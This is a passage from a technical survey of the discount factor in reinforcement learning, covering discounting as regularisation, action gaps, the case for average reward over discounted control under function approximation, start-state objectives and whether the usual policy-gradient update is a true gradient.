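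Statisticians call this kind of restriction regularisation. It makes a fitted model simpler than the data alone would suggest, so that it fits less of the noise. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed what discounting restricts in temporal-difference learning. Let γₑ be the evaluation factor, γ the lower guidance factor, V the estimate for the present state and V′ the estimate for the next. The error that drives each update can be rewritten as

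$$R + \gamma V' - V = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}R + \gamma_e V' - V - \frac{\gamma_e - \gamma}{\gamma}V\right].$$

The right-hand side is an update at the higher factor γₑ with a smaller step size, larger rewards and an extra term that pulls every estimate towards zero, exactly as a penalty on the squared estimate would. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the rewards are 10 percent larger and the pull is a tenth of the estimate.

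They tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, each with 16 cells. The agent estimated the values of a policy that moved at random, using 50-step runs and γₑ = 0.99. When it had few runs, a lower γ made its estimates much more accurate. A penalty on the squared weights, the standard regulariser in machine learning, helped about as much. The results were similar when the agent used its estimates to improve its policy over five rounds.

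Besides the quantity of data, the benefit of lowering γ depended on how evenly the data covered the states and how fast the process mixed. It was greater with even coverage and slow mixing. The result for mixing seems to conflict with Kakade's bound, which allows a low γ only when mixing is fast, but that bound concerns an agent that solves its problem exactly. When mixing is slow, a low γ introduces more bias, but a short run also samples the states less representatively, so there is more noise to suppress. In these grid worlds, the reduction in noise mattered more.

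Amit and colleagues also trained robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using the deep learning algorithm TD3 and at most 200,000 steps of experience. They repeated each setting with 20 random seeds and scored the final policies by undiscounted total reward over 1,000 episodes. Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, but lower values were generally better with less experience. As an example, Amit and colleagues cite γ = 0.8 for Ant, a four-legged robot. The results varied widely between robots, and the penalty on weights sometimes did better than a lower γ and sometimes worse. They recommend searching for the best γ for each task and amount of data.

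The same logic applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* bounds the agent's loss by two terms. One comes from errors in the data and falls as γ falls, while the other is the bias from using the wrong γ. The first term is larger when the data set is small or covers the good actions poorly, which favors a lower γ.

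That paper also proves that lowering γ is equivalent to a kind of pessimism about the model. Suppose the agent plans at γₑ but assumes that on each step, with probability ε, it will land in the worst possible state whatever it does. The worst state's value contributes equally to every action, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices, and the agent plans as if its discount factor were (1 − ε)γₑ. Planning at 0.9 instead of 0.99 is therefore equivalent to assuming about a 9 percent chance of landing in the worst state on each step.

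This equivalence also shows that the agent applies the same 9 percent to every action, however well it knows the consequences. That is like adding one imaginary observation for an action it has tried 10 times, and 100 for an action it has tried 1,000 times. Rathnam and co-authors identified this fault in 2024 and proposed setting the strength of the correction separately for each state and action. The fault may also help explain why Amit and colleagues found that discounting worked less well on uneven data.

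### Action gaps

In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) investigate why low discount factors, if they can help, so often fail with neural networks. They start from the view that designers usually want to maximize the undiscounted total reward over a limited time, and that γ is a setting to tune for that purpose.

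They first showed that a low γ can be best even for an agent that learns perfectly. In one of their tasks, an agent has 12 steps to collect a large and a small object. At a high γ, the best discounted policy heads for the large object first, and this route is too long to reach both in time. At a low γ, it takes the small object on the way and gets both. In another task, a small penalty comes before a large reward, and there a high γ is better. (A low γ wins in the first task because it favours shorter routes when time is short, so the example says little about tasks that never end.)

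To study learning itself, they used a row of 50 states with an exit at each end. Going left is the best action in every state at every discount factor, so any failure must come from the learning process. A tabular agent learned to go left at every γ they tried. Agents that shared parameters between neighbouring states failed once γ fell below a threshold, and the threshold was higher when more neighbours shared a parameter.

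Many researchers blamed such failures on small action gaps. A state's action gap is the difference in value between its best and second-best actions, and discounting shrinks it in states far from any reward. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying all rewards by 100, which enlarged every gap by the same factor, but performance barely changed. They then added 100 to every action's value, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values, and again found no significant change.

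They proposed that the trouble comes from gaps of very different sizes in different states. Consider a simplified row in which the left exit pays 1, the right exit pays nothing and the agent's moves never fail. In the state k steps from the left exit, going left is worth γ^(k−1). Going right first wastes two steps, so the gap is

$$\gamma^{k-1} - \gamma^{k+1} = \gamma^{k-1}(1-\gamma^2).$$

The gap in the first state is 1.6 times the gap in the 49th at γ = 0.99, 157 times at γ = 0.9, and nearly 300 trillion times at γ = 0.5. An approximation accurate enough for the states near the exit can therefore be far too coarse for the distant ones.

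Taking logarithms removes this variation, because the logarithms of the two values differ by 2 ln(1/γ) in every state. Van Seijen and colleagues built a version of Q-learning that stores logarithms of values, with adjustments for random outcomes and negative rewards. It learned to go left at low discount factors even when states shared parameters, which supports their explanation.

They also applied the method to DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and tested it on 55 Atari games. On the six games used for tuning, standard DQN did best at γ = 0.99 and the logarithmic version at 0.96. The logarithmic version performed strongly across the full set, though they doubted that the lower γ alone explained this. Much lower values, such as 0.5, did not improve the results.

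### From a useful setting to the owner's goal

Researchers in these studies lower γ when data are scarce and raise it when a problem mixes slowly. Having less data does not make the agent's owner more impatient, so a γ chosen this way cannot describe what the owner wants. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a γ an artificial discount factor, as opposed to one inherent in the task, such as an interest rate or a risk of stopping.

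Discounted return can still be the goal. Amit and colleagues scored their grid-world agents at γₑ = 0.99, so the lower guidance factor helped those agents towards a discounted goal. The data-centre owner in the earlier example faces an interest rate of 5 percent, which gives a real discount factor of about 0.9999995 per step. An engineer with a week of data might still train the controller at 0.99, and could have the same reason to do so if the owner wanted average reward instead.

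One way to tell the two roles apart is to imagine having unlimited data and computing time. The engineer would then have no reason to keep γ at 0.99, but the owner's interest rate would not change. By this test, γ was only a tuning parameter in the MuJoCo and Atari experiments, because the researchers judged the results by undiscounted totals. A warehouse owner may want something different from what researchers measure in simulated robots and video games.

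Even if an owner does want a discounted sum, an agent that can represent only some policies may have none that is best from every state, as Singh and colleagues pointed out in 1994.

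## The argument that discounted control has no objective, 2018 to 2019

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto came to share this concern soon after publishing the first edition of their textbook in 1998. They explain it in the second edition, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), and say that Singh and colleagues may have been the first to publish it. Section 10.4, "Deprecating the Discounted Setting", concerns control, the task of finding a good policy. (Estimating the values of a given policy is called prediction.) Sutton and Barto accept discounted control for agents that use tables, but they doubt that continuing problems should be defined by discounting when agents use function approximation.

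### Averaging the discounted returns

Sutton and Barto start with an extreme case, in which the agent's features are the same in every state, so it cannot tell states apart. An observer who sees only what the agent sees has just a stream of actions and rewards, with no beginning or end. One way to score the agent is to average the rewards over a long period. Another is to compute the discounted return from every step, but some of these returns would be large and others small. Since no step is special, the only reasonable choice is to average these returns too.

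That average equals the average reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Each reward counts in full in the return that starts just before it, is multiplied by γ in the return that starts one step earlier, by γ² in the one before that, and so on. Its total weight is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the same for every reward.

For example, suppose the rewards repeat 0, 0, 3 forever and γ is 0.5. The discounted returns from the three positions in the cycle are 0.857, 1.714 and 3.429. Their mean is 2, which is the average reward, 1, divided by 1 − γ.

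The same result holds when the states are known. Let J(π) be the mean of a policy's discounted values, with each state weighted by the share of time that the policy spends there:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v_\pi^\gamma(s).$$

The value of a state is its expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If P_π(s, s′) is the probability that the policy moves from s to s′, then

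$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, P_\pi(s,s')\right] v_\pi^\gamma(s').$$

The first sum is the average reward, r̄(π). The expression in square brackets is the probability of being in s′ one step after the agent's state has the stationary distribution. By the definition of "stationary", this is d_π(s′) again, so the second sum is J(π) itself. Therefore

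$$J(\pi) = \bar r(\pi) + \gamma J(\pi), \qquad \text{and so} \qquad J(\pi) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The alternating two-state example shows what happens to J as γ changes.

| Policy | J at γ = 0 | J at γ = 0.5 | J at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Fair coin | 0.55 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Always b | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

Changing γ multiplies every policy's J by the same number, so it cannot change the ranking. Even at γ = 0, where each value includes only the next reward, J ranks policies by their long-run average reward.

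Naik and colleagues point out that the identity does not require the weights to shrink by a constant proportion. It holds for any weighting of rewards by delay if the weights have a finite sum, which replaces 1/(1 − γ). The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are excluded because their sum is infinite.

Sutton and Barto conclude that γ has no role in defining the control problem under function approximation, though it may still be a parameter of the solution method. In *On-policy Control with Approximation*, Zhang and Stone's course slides on Sutton and Barto's chapter, a student asks why the argument applies only to approximation. The identity also holds for tables, but an agent with a table doesn't need to average its values over states, because some policy is best from every state.

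### Five premises

In 2019 Sutton made the case again with Abhishek Naik, Roshan Shariff, Niko Yasui and Hengshuai Yao. Naik and colleagues presented it at a workshop on optimisation at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They call discounting "fundamentally incompatible" with function approximation for control in continuing tasks. Their argument has five steps:

1. The standard definition calls a policy optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's from every state. This definition only partially orders the policies.
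2. Tables escape the difficulty, because they can represent every policy and one policy is best from every state.
3. With function approximation, the agent usually cannot represent that policy, so it should look for the best policy that it can represent.
4. The representable policies usually include none that is best from every state.
5. Unless someone supplies a function that gives each policy a single number, "best representable policy" is therefore undefined.

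Naik explains in the 2024 lecture that unranked pairs of policies cause no problem for a tabular agent. Each time the agent improves its policy, the new policy is at least as good as the last from every state, so the agent never has to choose between two unranked policies.

The third and fourth steps include the word "usually" because neither is a theorem. A neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function, so a large network might come very close to the optimal policy. An agent that can't represent the optimal policy may still have a best policy among those it can represent. In the alternating example, always choosing b is best from both states once γ is above 5/6.

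A high discount factor doesn't always help, though. Suppose a heating controller must use one setting, x, by day and by night. The ideal setting is 0 by day and 1 by night, and the reward is 1 minus the squared distance from the ideal. If day and night alternate one step at a time, the setting with the highest discounted value is

$$x = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma} \ \text{ starting by day}, \qquad x = \frac{1}{1+\gamma} \ \text{ starting by night}.$$

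The best values of x from the two states are 0.333 and 0.667 at γ = 0.5, and 0.497 and 0.503 at γ = 0.99. They differ for every γ below 1, so no single value is best from both states. The highest average reward is 0.75, at x = 0.5.

The fourth step can therefore hold at every discount factor, but the disagreement may be too small to matter. Either of the two discounted choices lowers average reward per step by about 0.000006 at γ = 0.99 and by 0.028 at γ = 0.5.

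Naik and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that a function giving each policy a number would guarantee an optimal representable policy, whatever the representation. Many agents choose actions through a formula that gives every action a probability above zero. In the alternating example, such an agent can choose b with a probability arbitrarily close to 1 but never exactly 1. Its average reward can therefore approach an upper limit but never reach it, so no representable policy is optimal. The same problem exists for every objective, discounted or not, and it makes little practical difference.

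### Which states should count?

The fifth step leaves open the possibility that someone could supply the missing function. Naik and colleagues consider weighted averages of the discounted values,

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\, v_\pi^\gamma(s),$$

in which the weights μ determine which states matter most when the agent cannot do well in all of them.

The start-state objective weights each state by the probability of starting there. Naik and colleagues reject it because it gives too much importance to the early part of the agent's life. The agent may never return to its starting states, and the states it meets later may look nothing like them. They call it "nonsensical" to ask a long-lived agent to maximise short-term reward at the start.

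Suppose a warehouse controller makes one decision an hour with γ = 0.99. The first 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, make up 95 percent of its start-state score. This would not matter to a tabular agent, because it could use a policy that is best from every state. An agent that shares parameters across states may have to choose between acting well in the first two weeks and acting well in the fifth year, and the start-state objective favours the first two weeks.

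If the weights are instead the policy's stationary distribution, the score is the average reward divided by 1 − γ. Naik and colleagues consider these weights more meaningful because they reflect the states the agent will experience.

In a footnote, Naik and colleagues mention 2017 work by Martha White that multiplies the stationary distribution by an "interest function", which lets a designer give some states more weight than others. They treat the resulting scores as generalisations of average reward. The scores reduce to average reward if the designer is equally interested in every state, but otherwise γ can affect the ranking of policies again. In the alternating example, a designer interested only in state 1 prefers always choosing a when γ is below 5/6 and always choosing b when it is above.

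Any other fixed weights would also rank every pair of policies. Naik and colleagues object that someone would have to tell the agent the weights, since it can't observe them. In their view, such an objective evaluates the agent on a different decision problem, with the same transitions but a different starting distribution. They say it might be useful in some applications, but they consider it an extension of the reinforcement learning framework and don't pursue it.

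They also consider raising γ towards 1, which can mean two things. One is to multiply each policy's value by 1 − γ, take the limit, and pick the policy with the highest limit. This is the same as maximising average reward, and the choice of μ no longer matters. The other is to find the best policy at each γ and track how it changes as γ rises, which leads to a Blackwell-optimal policy if the agent can represent every policy.

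Algorithms usually take the second route, but Naik and colleagues see two practical obstacles. The discount factor must exceed a critical value that depends on the unknown environment, and most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1. This instability has become a less serious problem. In the 2024 lecture, Naik shows that Q-learning stays stable at large discount factors on three test problems when the agent subtracts its average reward from every reward.

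### Why Q-learning can still choose the wrong loop

Naik and colleagues warn that an algorithm that maximises discounted value does not necessarily maximise average reward, although the identity seems to imply that it must, whatever its γ. Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action it actually takes next. Both algorithms choose the action with the highest estimated discounted value in the current state, which is not the same as maximising J.

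The two-loop problem shows the difference even for a tabular agent. At γ = 0.8, going left has the higher discounted value from all nine states, so a Q-learning agent goes left, even though going right has the higher J.

| At γ = 0.8 | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted value of state 0 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| Mean value of the states the policy visits | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average reward | 0.2 | 0.4 |

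Under the left policy, the agent goes round the left loop, where the four states after state 0 have values between 0.61 and 1.19. Under the right policy, it goes round the right loop, where the values rise from 1.52 to 2.97 as the agent approaches the reward of 2. Switching from left to right lowers the value of all nine states, but the agent then spends its time in states with higher values, so the average value of the states it visits still rises.

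Q-learning compares actions from the agent's current state and ignores how a new policy would change the share of time spent in each state. J depends on those shares, so the identity is consistent with Q-learning's behaviour. Naik and colleagues say that for methods that act greedily, γ is more than a tuning parameter because it changes the problem being solved. An algorithm that adjusted the policy to raise J directly would maximise average reward at any γ, so the choice of γ would not change the problem.

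The table also offers a possible defence of discounting. Someone who wants to maximise discounted reward at γ = 0.8 should prefer going left from every state, yet J is higher for going right. For that person, J is a poor summary of the discounted values, because it credits the policy of going right for spending time in better states.

### How policy improvement fails

Sutton and Barto trace the trouble with discounted control under approximation to the loss of the policy improvement theorem, which guarantees that tabular methods make progress. Let q_π(s, a) be the value of taking action a once in state s and following policy π from then on. If a new policy π′ satisfies

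$$q_\pi(s, \pi'(s)) \ge v_\pi^\gamma(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

then π′ is at least as good as π from every state. To see why, suppose the agent follows π′ for one step and then returns to π. By assumption, it does at least as well as by following π throughout. Following π′ for two steps is at least as good as following it for one, by the same assumption applied to the state it reaches after the first step. Repeating this argument extends π′ to the whole future.

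A tabular agent can always meet the condition because it can change its action in one state without affecting the others, but an agent that shares parameters often can't. In the alternating example at γ = 0.5, always choosing b is worth 0.8 from state 1, while choosing a once and then returning to b is worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.8. A tabular agent that always chose b would therefore switch to a in state 1 only, which would give it the best policy of all.

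The agent with shared parameters has to switch in both states. The value of state 1 rises to only 1.333, the value of state 2 falls from 1.6 to 0.667, and the average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5. In state 2, b now looks better, at 1.867 against 0.667. If the agent switches to b, it returns to its starting policy and can go on switching forever. Sutton and Barto mention this kind of behaviour, in which an algorithm "chatters" between policies instead of settling on one.

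Raising γ does not solve the problem. At γ = 0.9, always choosing b is the best representable policy from both states, but choosing a once in state 1 still looks better (6.68 versus 5.68).

Replacing discounted values with differential values does not restore policy improvement either. When the agent always chooses b, state 1 has a differential value of −0.3 and state 2 has 0.3. Choosing a once in state 1 is worth 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the average-reward agent also switches to a, and it later switches back to b for the same reason. Sutton and Barto concede that average-reward and episodic methods lack the policy improvement theorem as well, so its failure is a poor reason to prefer average reward. Average reward does provide a single number here that shows the switch from b to a was a mistake, but a start-state objective would too.

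Zhang and Stone explain that the theorem no longer holds when value estimates share parameters, because updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. An agent that acts greedily on slightly wrong values can then perform disproportionately badly.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can either wait, with a reward of −0.17 per step, or leave for a state where it receives zero reward forever. Leaving is better, so both states have a true value of 0. If the agent estimates the value of its present state as 0.1 and the other as −0.1, it values waiting at −0.17 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08 and leaving at 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09. It therefore waits forever and gets a discounted return of −1.7, even though each estimate is off by only 0.1.

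*Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025), the online release of a paper from 2000, makes this point for errors of any size. It also observes that, conversely, a set of value functions that contains no accurate one may still contain one that leads to an optimal policy. The paper therefore proposes adjusting the agent's parameters in a direction that raises its average reward, until that reward reaches a local maximum, instead of aiming for accurate values.

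Sutton and Barto recommend a similar approach. They replace policy improvement with the policy-gradient theorem, which gives a formula for how a small change in a policy's parameters affects its score. The theorem also has a version for the discounted start-state objective, so it doesn't determine which score to use.

### What the argument proves

The case against discounting combines mathematical results with opinions about what a continuing task is.

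| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Comparing discounted values state by state leaves some policies unranked | True by example |
| With a table, some policy is best from every state | Theorem |
| Representable policies usually include none that is best from every state | Generalisation from examples |
| Averaging a policy's values over its own stationary distribution gives r̄/(1 − γ) | Theorem, if the distribution does not depend on the start |
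| For any fixed weights, values multiplied by 1 − γ tend to the average reward as γ approaches 1 | Theorem, under the same condition |
| The starting states deserve no special weight | Judgement |
| Other fixed weights belong to a different kind of problem | Judgement |

The 2019 paper's title is accurate for the standard definition of optimality, which compares lists of values instead of maximising a number. But the start-state objective assigns a number to every policy, so it is an optimisation problem by the paper's own standard. Naik and colleagues reject it because they think it measures the wrong thing. A reader who disagrees with them about the starting states can accept every theorem in the table and continue to discount.

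There is a reasonable case for their judgement. A data centre may run for 15 years, and few owners would want a controller tuned for its first few hours. The designer may also not know which states the agent will start in. But the complaint that the agent would need extra information is weaker against the start-state objective than against other weights, because Naik and colleagues include the starting distribution μ₀ in their own definition of a decision problem.

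Naik's 2024 thesis defines a continuing problem as one in which the consequences of a decision can last as long as the agent does. Average reward fits this definition well when a decision permanently affects the agent's rewards, but less well when the agent can only delay a loss. Suppose the Mars rover will eventually break its sensor under any policy. The average reward then depends only on the rewards the rover receives with a broken sensor, so breaking it tomorrow scores the same as breaking it in ten years, even though the rover's owner cares most about that delay.

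Naik and colleagues also assume "mild conditions" that exclude multichain problems, in which average reward can fail to rank policies too.

### The argument in recent work

Researchers in several fields now cite the 2019 paper as a reason to use average reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* cites it for agents whose goals are logical rules about endless behaviour, such as "keep returning to the charging station forever". The method turns the rule into a small machine that tracks the agent's progress and issues rewards, and the agent learns to maximise the average reward.

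The method covers rules that no finite stretch of behaviour can break. For example, a robot that must keep returning to its charger can stay away for a million steps and still satisfy the rule by returning regularly from then on. No finite stretch affects average reward either, so it suits these rules with or without function approximation.

That match supports the choice better than the 2019 argument does. The method assumes a finite set of states and uses Differential Q-learning, whose convergence proof covers the tabular case. In that case, an optimal discounted policy would exist for every γ, but it might not satisfy the rule, because an agent that discounts steeply may give too little weight to its later behavior.

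Economists have used the argument to study whether pricing software can learn to keep prices high without an agreement between firms. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulates two competing firms that use neural networks to set prices. The networks learn with a version of the average-reward soft actor-critic algorithm published in 2025.

Frick uses average profit for two reasons. The first is that short time steps require a discount factor very close to 1, which causes numerical problems for Q-learning. If a firm changes its price every half hour, a discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces the value of profit a year away by a factor of about 10⁷⁷, and no real firm is that impatient. The second is the claim by Naik and colleagues that maximising discounted profit is not a well-defined problem under function approximation.

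Even so, Frick uses a discount factor again to judge the results. To test whether high prices are stable, he makes one firm undercut the other for a single period and checks whether it gains overall. Average profit can't show this, because a single period has no effect on a long-run average. If a firm gains 20 percent in one period and its rival never retaliates, the average gain is 10 percent over two periods, 0.2 percent over a hundred, and zero in the limit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gain settles at 1 percent.

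By this test, undercutting was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases after 50,000 periods. Frick chose 0.95 to allow comparison with earlier work on Q-learning, and he notes that a lower value would make more deviations profitable. He also considers the test somewhat unfair to agents that did not learn to maximise discounted profit.

A discount factor of 0.95 is hard to defend as a real preference. If a period lasts an hour, profit a day later is worth only 29 percent as much as profit now. But whether a firm gains from undercutting its rival does depend on how much it values profit now over profit later. Average reward gives the learning algorithm a goal here, though it doesn't fully describe what the firm cares about.

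*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) raises an objection closer to Schwartz's. In its example, a robot on a line of six positions should reach the last one, and each step before it arrives has a cost. Never arriving would have an infinite total cost without discounting, but with discounting, a constant cost of c per step adds up to only c/(1 − γ), which is 10 when c is 1 and γ is 0.9. If reaching the goal costs more than that, the best discounted policy is to walk away from the goal and never return. The paper calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" and names average cost as an alternative. The example needs only a six-entry table, so the objection is to choosing a low γ and does not depend on function approximation.

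Other recent teaching material keeps the discount factor in the goal. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, defines the return of a continuing task as a discounted sum and says the discount factor "is part of the objective". The robotics problems Lee covers have continuous states and actions, so they require function approximation. Lee warns that guarantees proved for tabular methods do not automatically carry over.

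Lee also proves that if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the equation for the best discounted values has a single solution, even when there are infinitely many states. Continuous states alone therefore don't make discounted profit ill-posed. The problem arises only when the agent cannot represent the policy that those best values call for. This weakens Frick's case for dismissing some earlier theoretical results on pricing, which rests partly on the view that discounted profit is ill-posed in continuous state spaces.

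Lee distinguishes the discount factor from the physical time between decisions, but if γ is part of a robot's objective, engineers have to adjust it when they change how often the robot acts. With γ left at 0.99, going from 50 to 100 decisions per second would shorten the robot's horizon from about two seconds to one, which would change its objective.

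## Answers that keep the discount, 2019 to 2022

One can accept the theorems behind the 2019 argument and still keep the discount by maximising the start-state objective, which is the discounted value averaged over a fixed distribution of starting states. This objective gives each policy a single number, so it can rank any two policies, even if the agent can represent only a few.

Naik and colleagues object that this score gives "undue importance" to the early part of an agent's life. A defender can answer that an owner with a real time preference wants early rewards to count more. How much more depends on γ. An owner who discounts at 5 percent a year, perhaps because of a loan, puts half of the weight on the first 14 years and half on everything after. Few people would call this owner short-sighted. The objection is strongest against values such as the warehouse controller's 0.99 per hour,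 which hardly any owner would choose as a time preference.

Even for an owner who really is that impatient, the start-state objective has a practical drawback if the controller learns on the job, in one endless run. After 300 hours, 95 percent of the controller's score is settled, so whatever it learns later can affect only the remaining 5 percent. The objective makes more sense for an agent that engineers train in a simulator before installing it, or for a firm that keeps opening similar warehouses.

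### A choice that reverses one step later

The alternating two-state example shows another drawback. Action a gives a reward of 1 in state 1, action b gives a reward of 1.2 in state 2, and the agent must use one rule for both states. Suppose an owner with γ = 0.5 chooses the rule when the agent is in state 1, then reconsiders the choice on later steps.

| When the owner chooses | Always a | Always b | Choice |
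|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, in state 1 | 1.333 | 0.8 | Always a |
| One step later, in state 2 | 0.667 | 1.6 | Always b |
| Two steps later, in state 1 | 1.333 | 0.8 | Always a |

The owner changes their mind on every step, although Strotz proved that people who discount at a constant rate keep to their plans. The change comes from the first reward, not from the weights on rewards. Seen from state 1, "always a" is better because its first reward is 1 instead of 0. One step later the agent has already collected that reward, and b is better for the steps that remain. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) took up Strotz's question for artificial agents in *Time Consistent Discounting*, and characterised the consistent discount functions when an agent's discounting may change with its age.

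This reversal is milder than the kind Strotz worried about. A person who plans to wait for the larger prize and then takes the smaller one acts against their earlier self's wishes. Here the earlier self would approve, because at the start, taking a once and then b forever is worth 1.8, while always taking a is worth 1.333. The owner would have chosen that plan if the agent could carry it out. The same holds for any exponential discounter, because a change that raises the value of a later state also raises the value of the states that lead to it.

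An owner who chose again on every step would get a in state 1 and b in state 2, which is the best policy, but the owner would have to do the switching because the agent's own policy can't. If nobody can intervene, the first choice is final. The agent then earns 0.5 per step forever instead of 0.6, and on every second step its owner would rather have chosen b. Ranking the rules by average reward avoids this reversal, because removing the first reward doesn't change the average.

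The reversal also depends on where the agent starts. If it starts in state 1 with probability μ, the owner picks a when μ is above 7/11 and b when μ is below it. One step later, the probability of being in state 1 is 1 − μ, so for any μ between 4/11 and 7/11 the owner picks b both times. When μ is 1/2, the starting distribution is the stationary distribution, so the start-state objective equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ.

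### Bellman's principle and the "classical" objective

Most of dynamic programming relies on a principle that Richard Bellman stated in 1954. Whatever the first state and decisions are, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal from the state that results. Thomas, Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *Classical Policy Gradient*, point out that the start-state objective can violate this principle under function approximation. The conflict is worst when γ is small and the agent can start in only a few states. "Always a" is an example, since it is the best representable rule from state 1 but not from state 2, where the first decision leads.

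They wanted an objective that kept the discount but cared about later states too. An average of discounted values over fixed positive weights on all states would respect the old partial order, in the sense that a policy at least as good from every state would never score lower. But an agent learning from experience can't sample states from whatever distribution it likes. They therefore settled for the states that the agent actually visits. For an episode of at most h steps, their "classical" objective is

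$$f(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v_\pi^\gamma(s),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the expected share of the h steps that the policy spends in state s.

This has the same form as the 1994 proposal of Singh and colleagues, cut off after h steps. The cut-off has an odd effect. The first reward counts only in the value of the first state. The second counts in full in the value of the second state and γ times in the value of the first, and so on. Apart from a factor of 1/h, the k-th reward therefore has the weight

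$$1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.5 the weights are 1, 1.5, 1.75, rising towards 2. An agent that maximises f therefore prefers a reward of 1 on the next step to 1.2 now, because the later reward is weighted to 1.5. Neither a preference for earlier rewards nor indifference to timing would lead to that choice. In a very long episode nearly every reward has a weight close to 1/(1 − γ), so f ranks policies almost exactly as average reward does.

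Thomas and colleagues admit that f does not preserve the partial order, and that in some examples it recommends unreasonable behaviour. It is also hard to maximise. The gradient of f credits each action with its own discounted value and with the action values at every later step of the episode, because an early action affects which states come later. They succeeded only with simple methods that learn from whole episodes, and didn't know how to add the usual techniques for reducing noise.

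One of their open questions was whether popular learning programs, which do not maximise the start-state objective, might be maximising f by accident.

### The factor that most programs leave out

According to the policy-gradient theorem, an agent that wants to raise its start-state score should move its parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, q_\pi(S_t,A_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)\right].$$

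The discount factor appears twice here. The action value q discounts rewards from step t onwards, and γᵗ discounts everything at step t because step t is already t steps away from the starting state. Most programs keep the discount inside q and drop the γᵗ.

A practical reason for dropping the factor γᵗ is that it shrinks so quickly that the agent in effect stops learning. At γ = 0.99, it is about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps. Thomas (2012), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, derived versions of several methods that include the factor and found that their updates soon shrink to almost nothing. He called this "a curse of the choice of objective function" when an agent's later states differ from its early ones, because the objective requires the agent to ignore its later experience.

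In his test problem, a state variable rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. At each step the agent loses the squared difference between its action and the current state, but it can only learn a single number θ to use throughout. Without discounting, the best θ is about 0.5. At γ = 0.995 it is about 0.45, and at γ = 0.5 it is about 0.01, because only the first few states matter. The methods found these lower values when they included the factor γᵗ, but stayed near 0.5 at every γ when they omitted it.

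Whether 0.5 is a mistake depends on the owner. The mean squared error over the whole run is almost four times as large at θ = 0.01 as at θ = 0.5, so most owners would welcome the programming shortcut, but an owner who truly discounted at γ = 0.5 would not welcome it.

In the alternating example, programs without the factor γᵗ maximise average reward, though this does not mean they always do. Making action a slightly more likely produces a gain proportional to 1 in state 1 and a loss proportional to 1.2 in state 2. If the agent starts in state 1 and uses γᵗ with γ = 0.5, the states get total weights of 1.333 and 0.667, so the gain is larger and the agent learns a. Without γᵗ, the two states count equally, so the loss is larger and the agent learns b, which has the higher average reward.

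But the two-loop problem gives the opposite result. At γ = 0.8, the discounted values at state 0, the only state with a choice, favour the left loop, so the agent learns to go left with or without the factor, even though going right has twice the average reward. The same update finds the best average-reward policy in one problem and the best discounted policy in the other. Thomas proved that the two directions agree when the policy's effect on the stationary distribution, weighted by the values of the states, cancels out. This happens in the alternating example because the policy doesn't affect which state comes next.

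### Why the usual update is not a gradient

Nota and Thomas (2020) showed in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that, for any γ below 1, no single formula for an objective has the usual update as its gradient in every problem.

A version of their example needs only two decisions. The agent starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 with probability x; otherwise the episode ends. In state 2 it takes an action that pays 1 with probability y, and then the episode ends. Its start-state score is γxy. If x and y are the parameters, the two directions are

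$$\text{true gradient: } (\gamma y,\ \gamma x), \qquad \text{usual update: } (\gamma y,\ x).$$

If the usual update were the gradient of some function, the changes in that function around any closed path would add up to zero. From x = 0 and y = 0, raising x to 1 adds nothing, because y is 0. Raising y to 1 then adds 1. Lowering x back to 0 subtracts γ, and lowering y back to 0 changes nothing. The total is 1 − γ, so no such function exists unless γ = 1. Nota and Thomas use an equivalent test that compares mixed second derivatives. They trace the problem to the update ignoring how a change in the policy changes the states that the agent visits.

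This answers the question about f, because f has a gradient. The usual update resembles one part of that gradient but omits the part that accounts for changes in the states visited.

An update can still be useful without being a gradient. The temporal-difference update isn't a gradient either, yet with linear function approximation it converges close to the best available estimate. Nota and Thomas therefore asked whether the usual policy gradient update at least avoids the worst possible policy, and found that it does not always do so.

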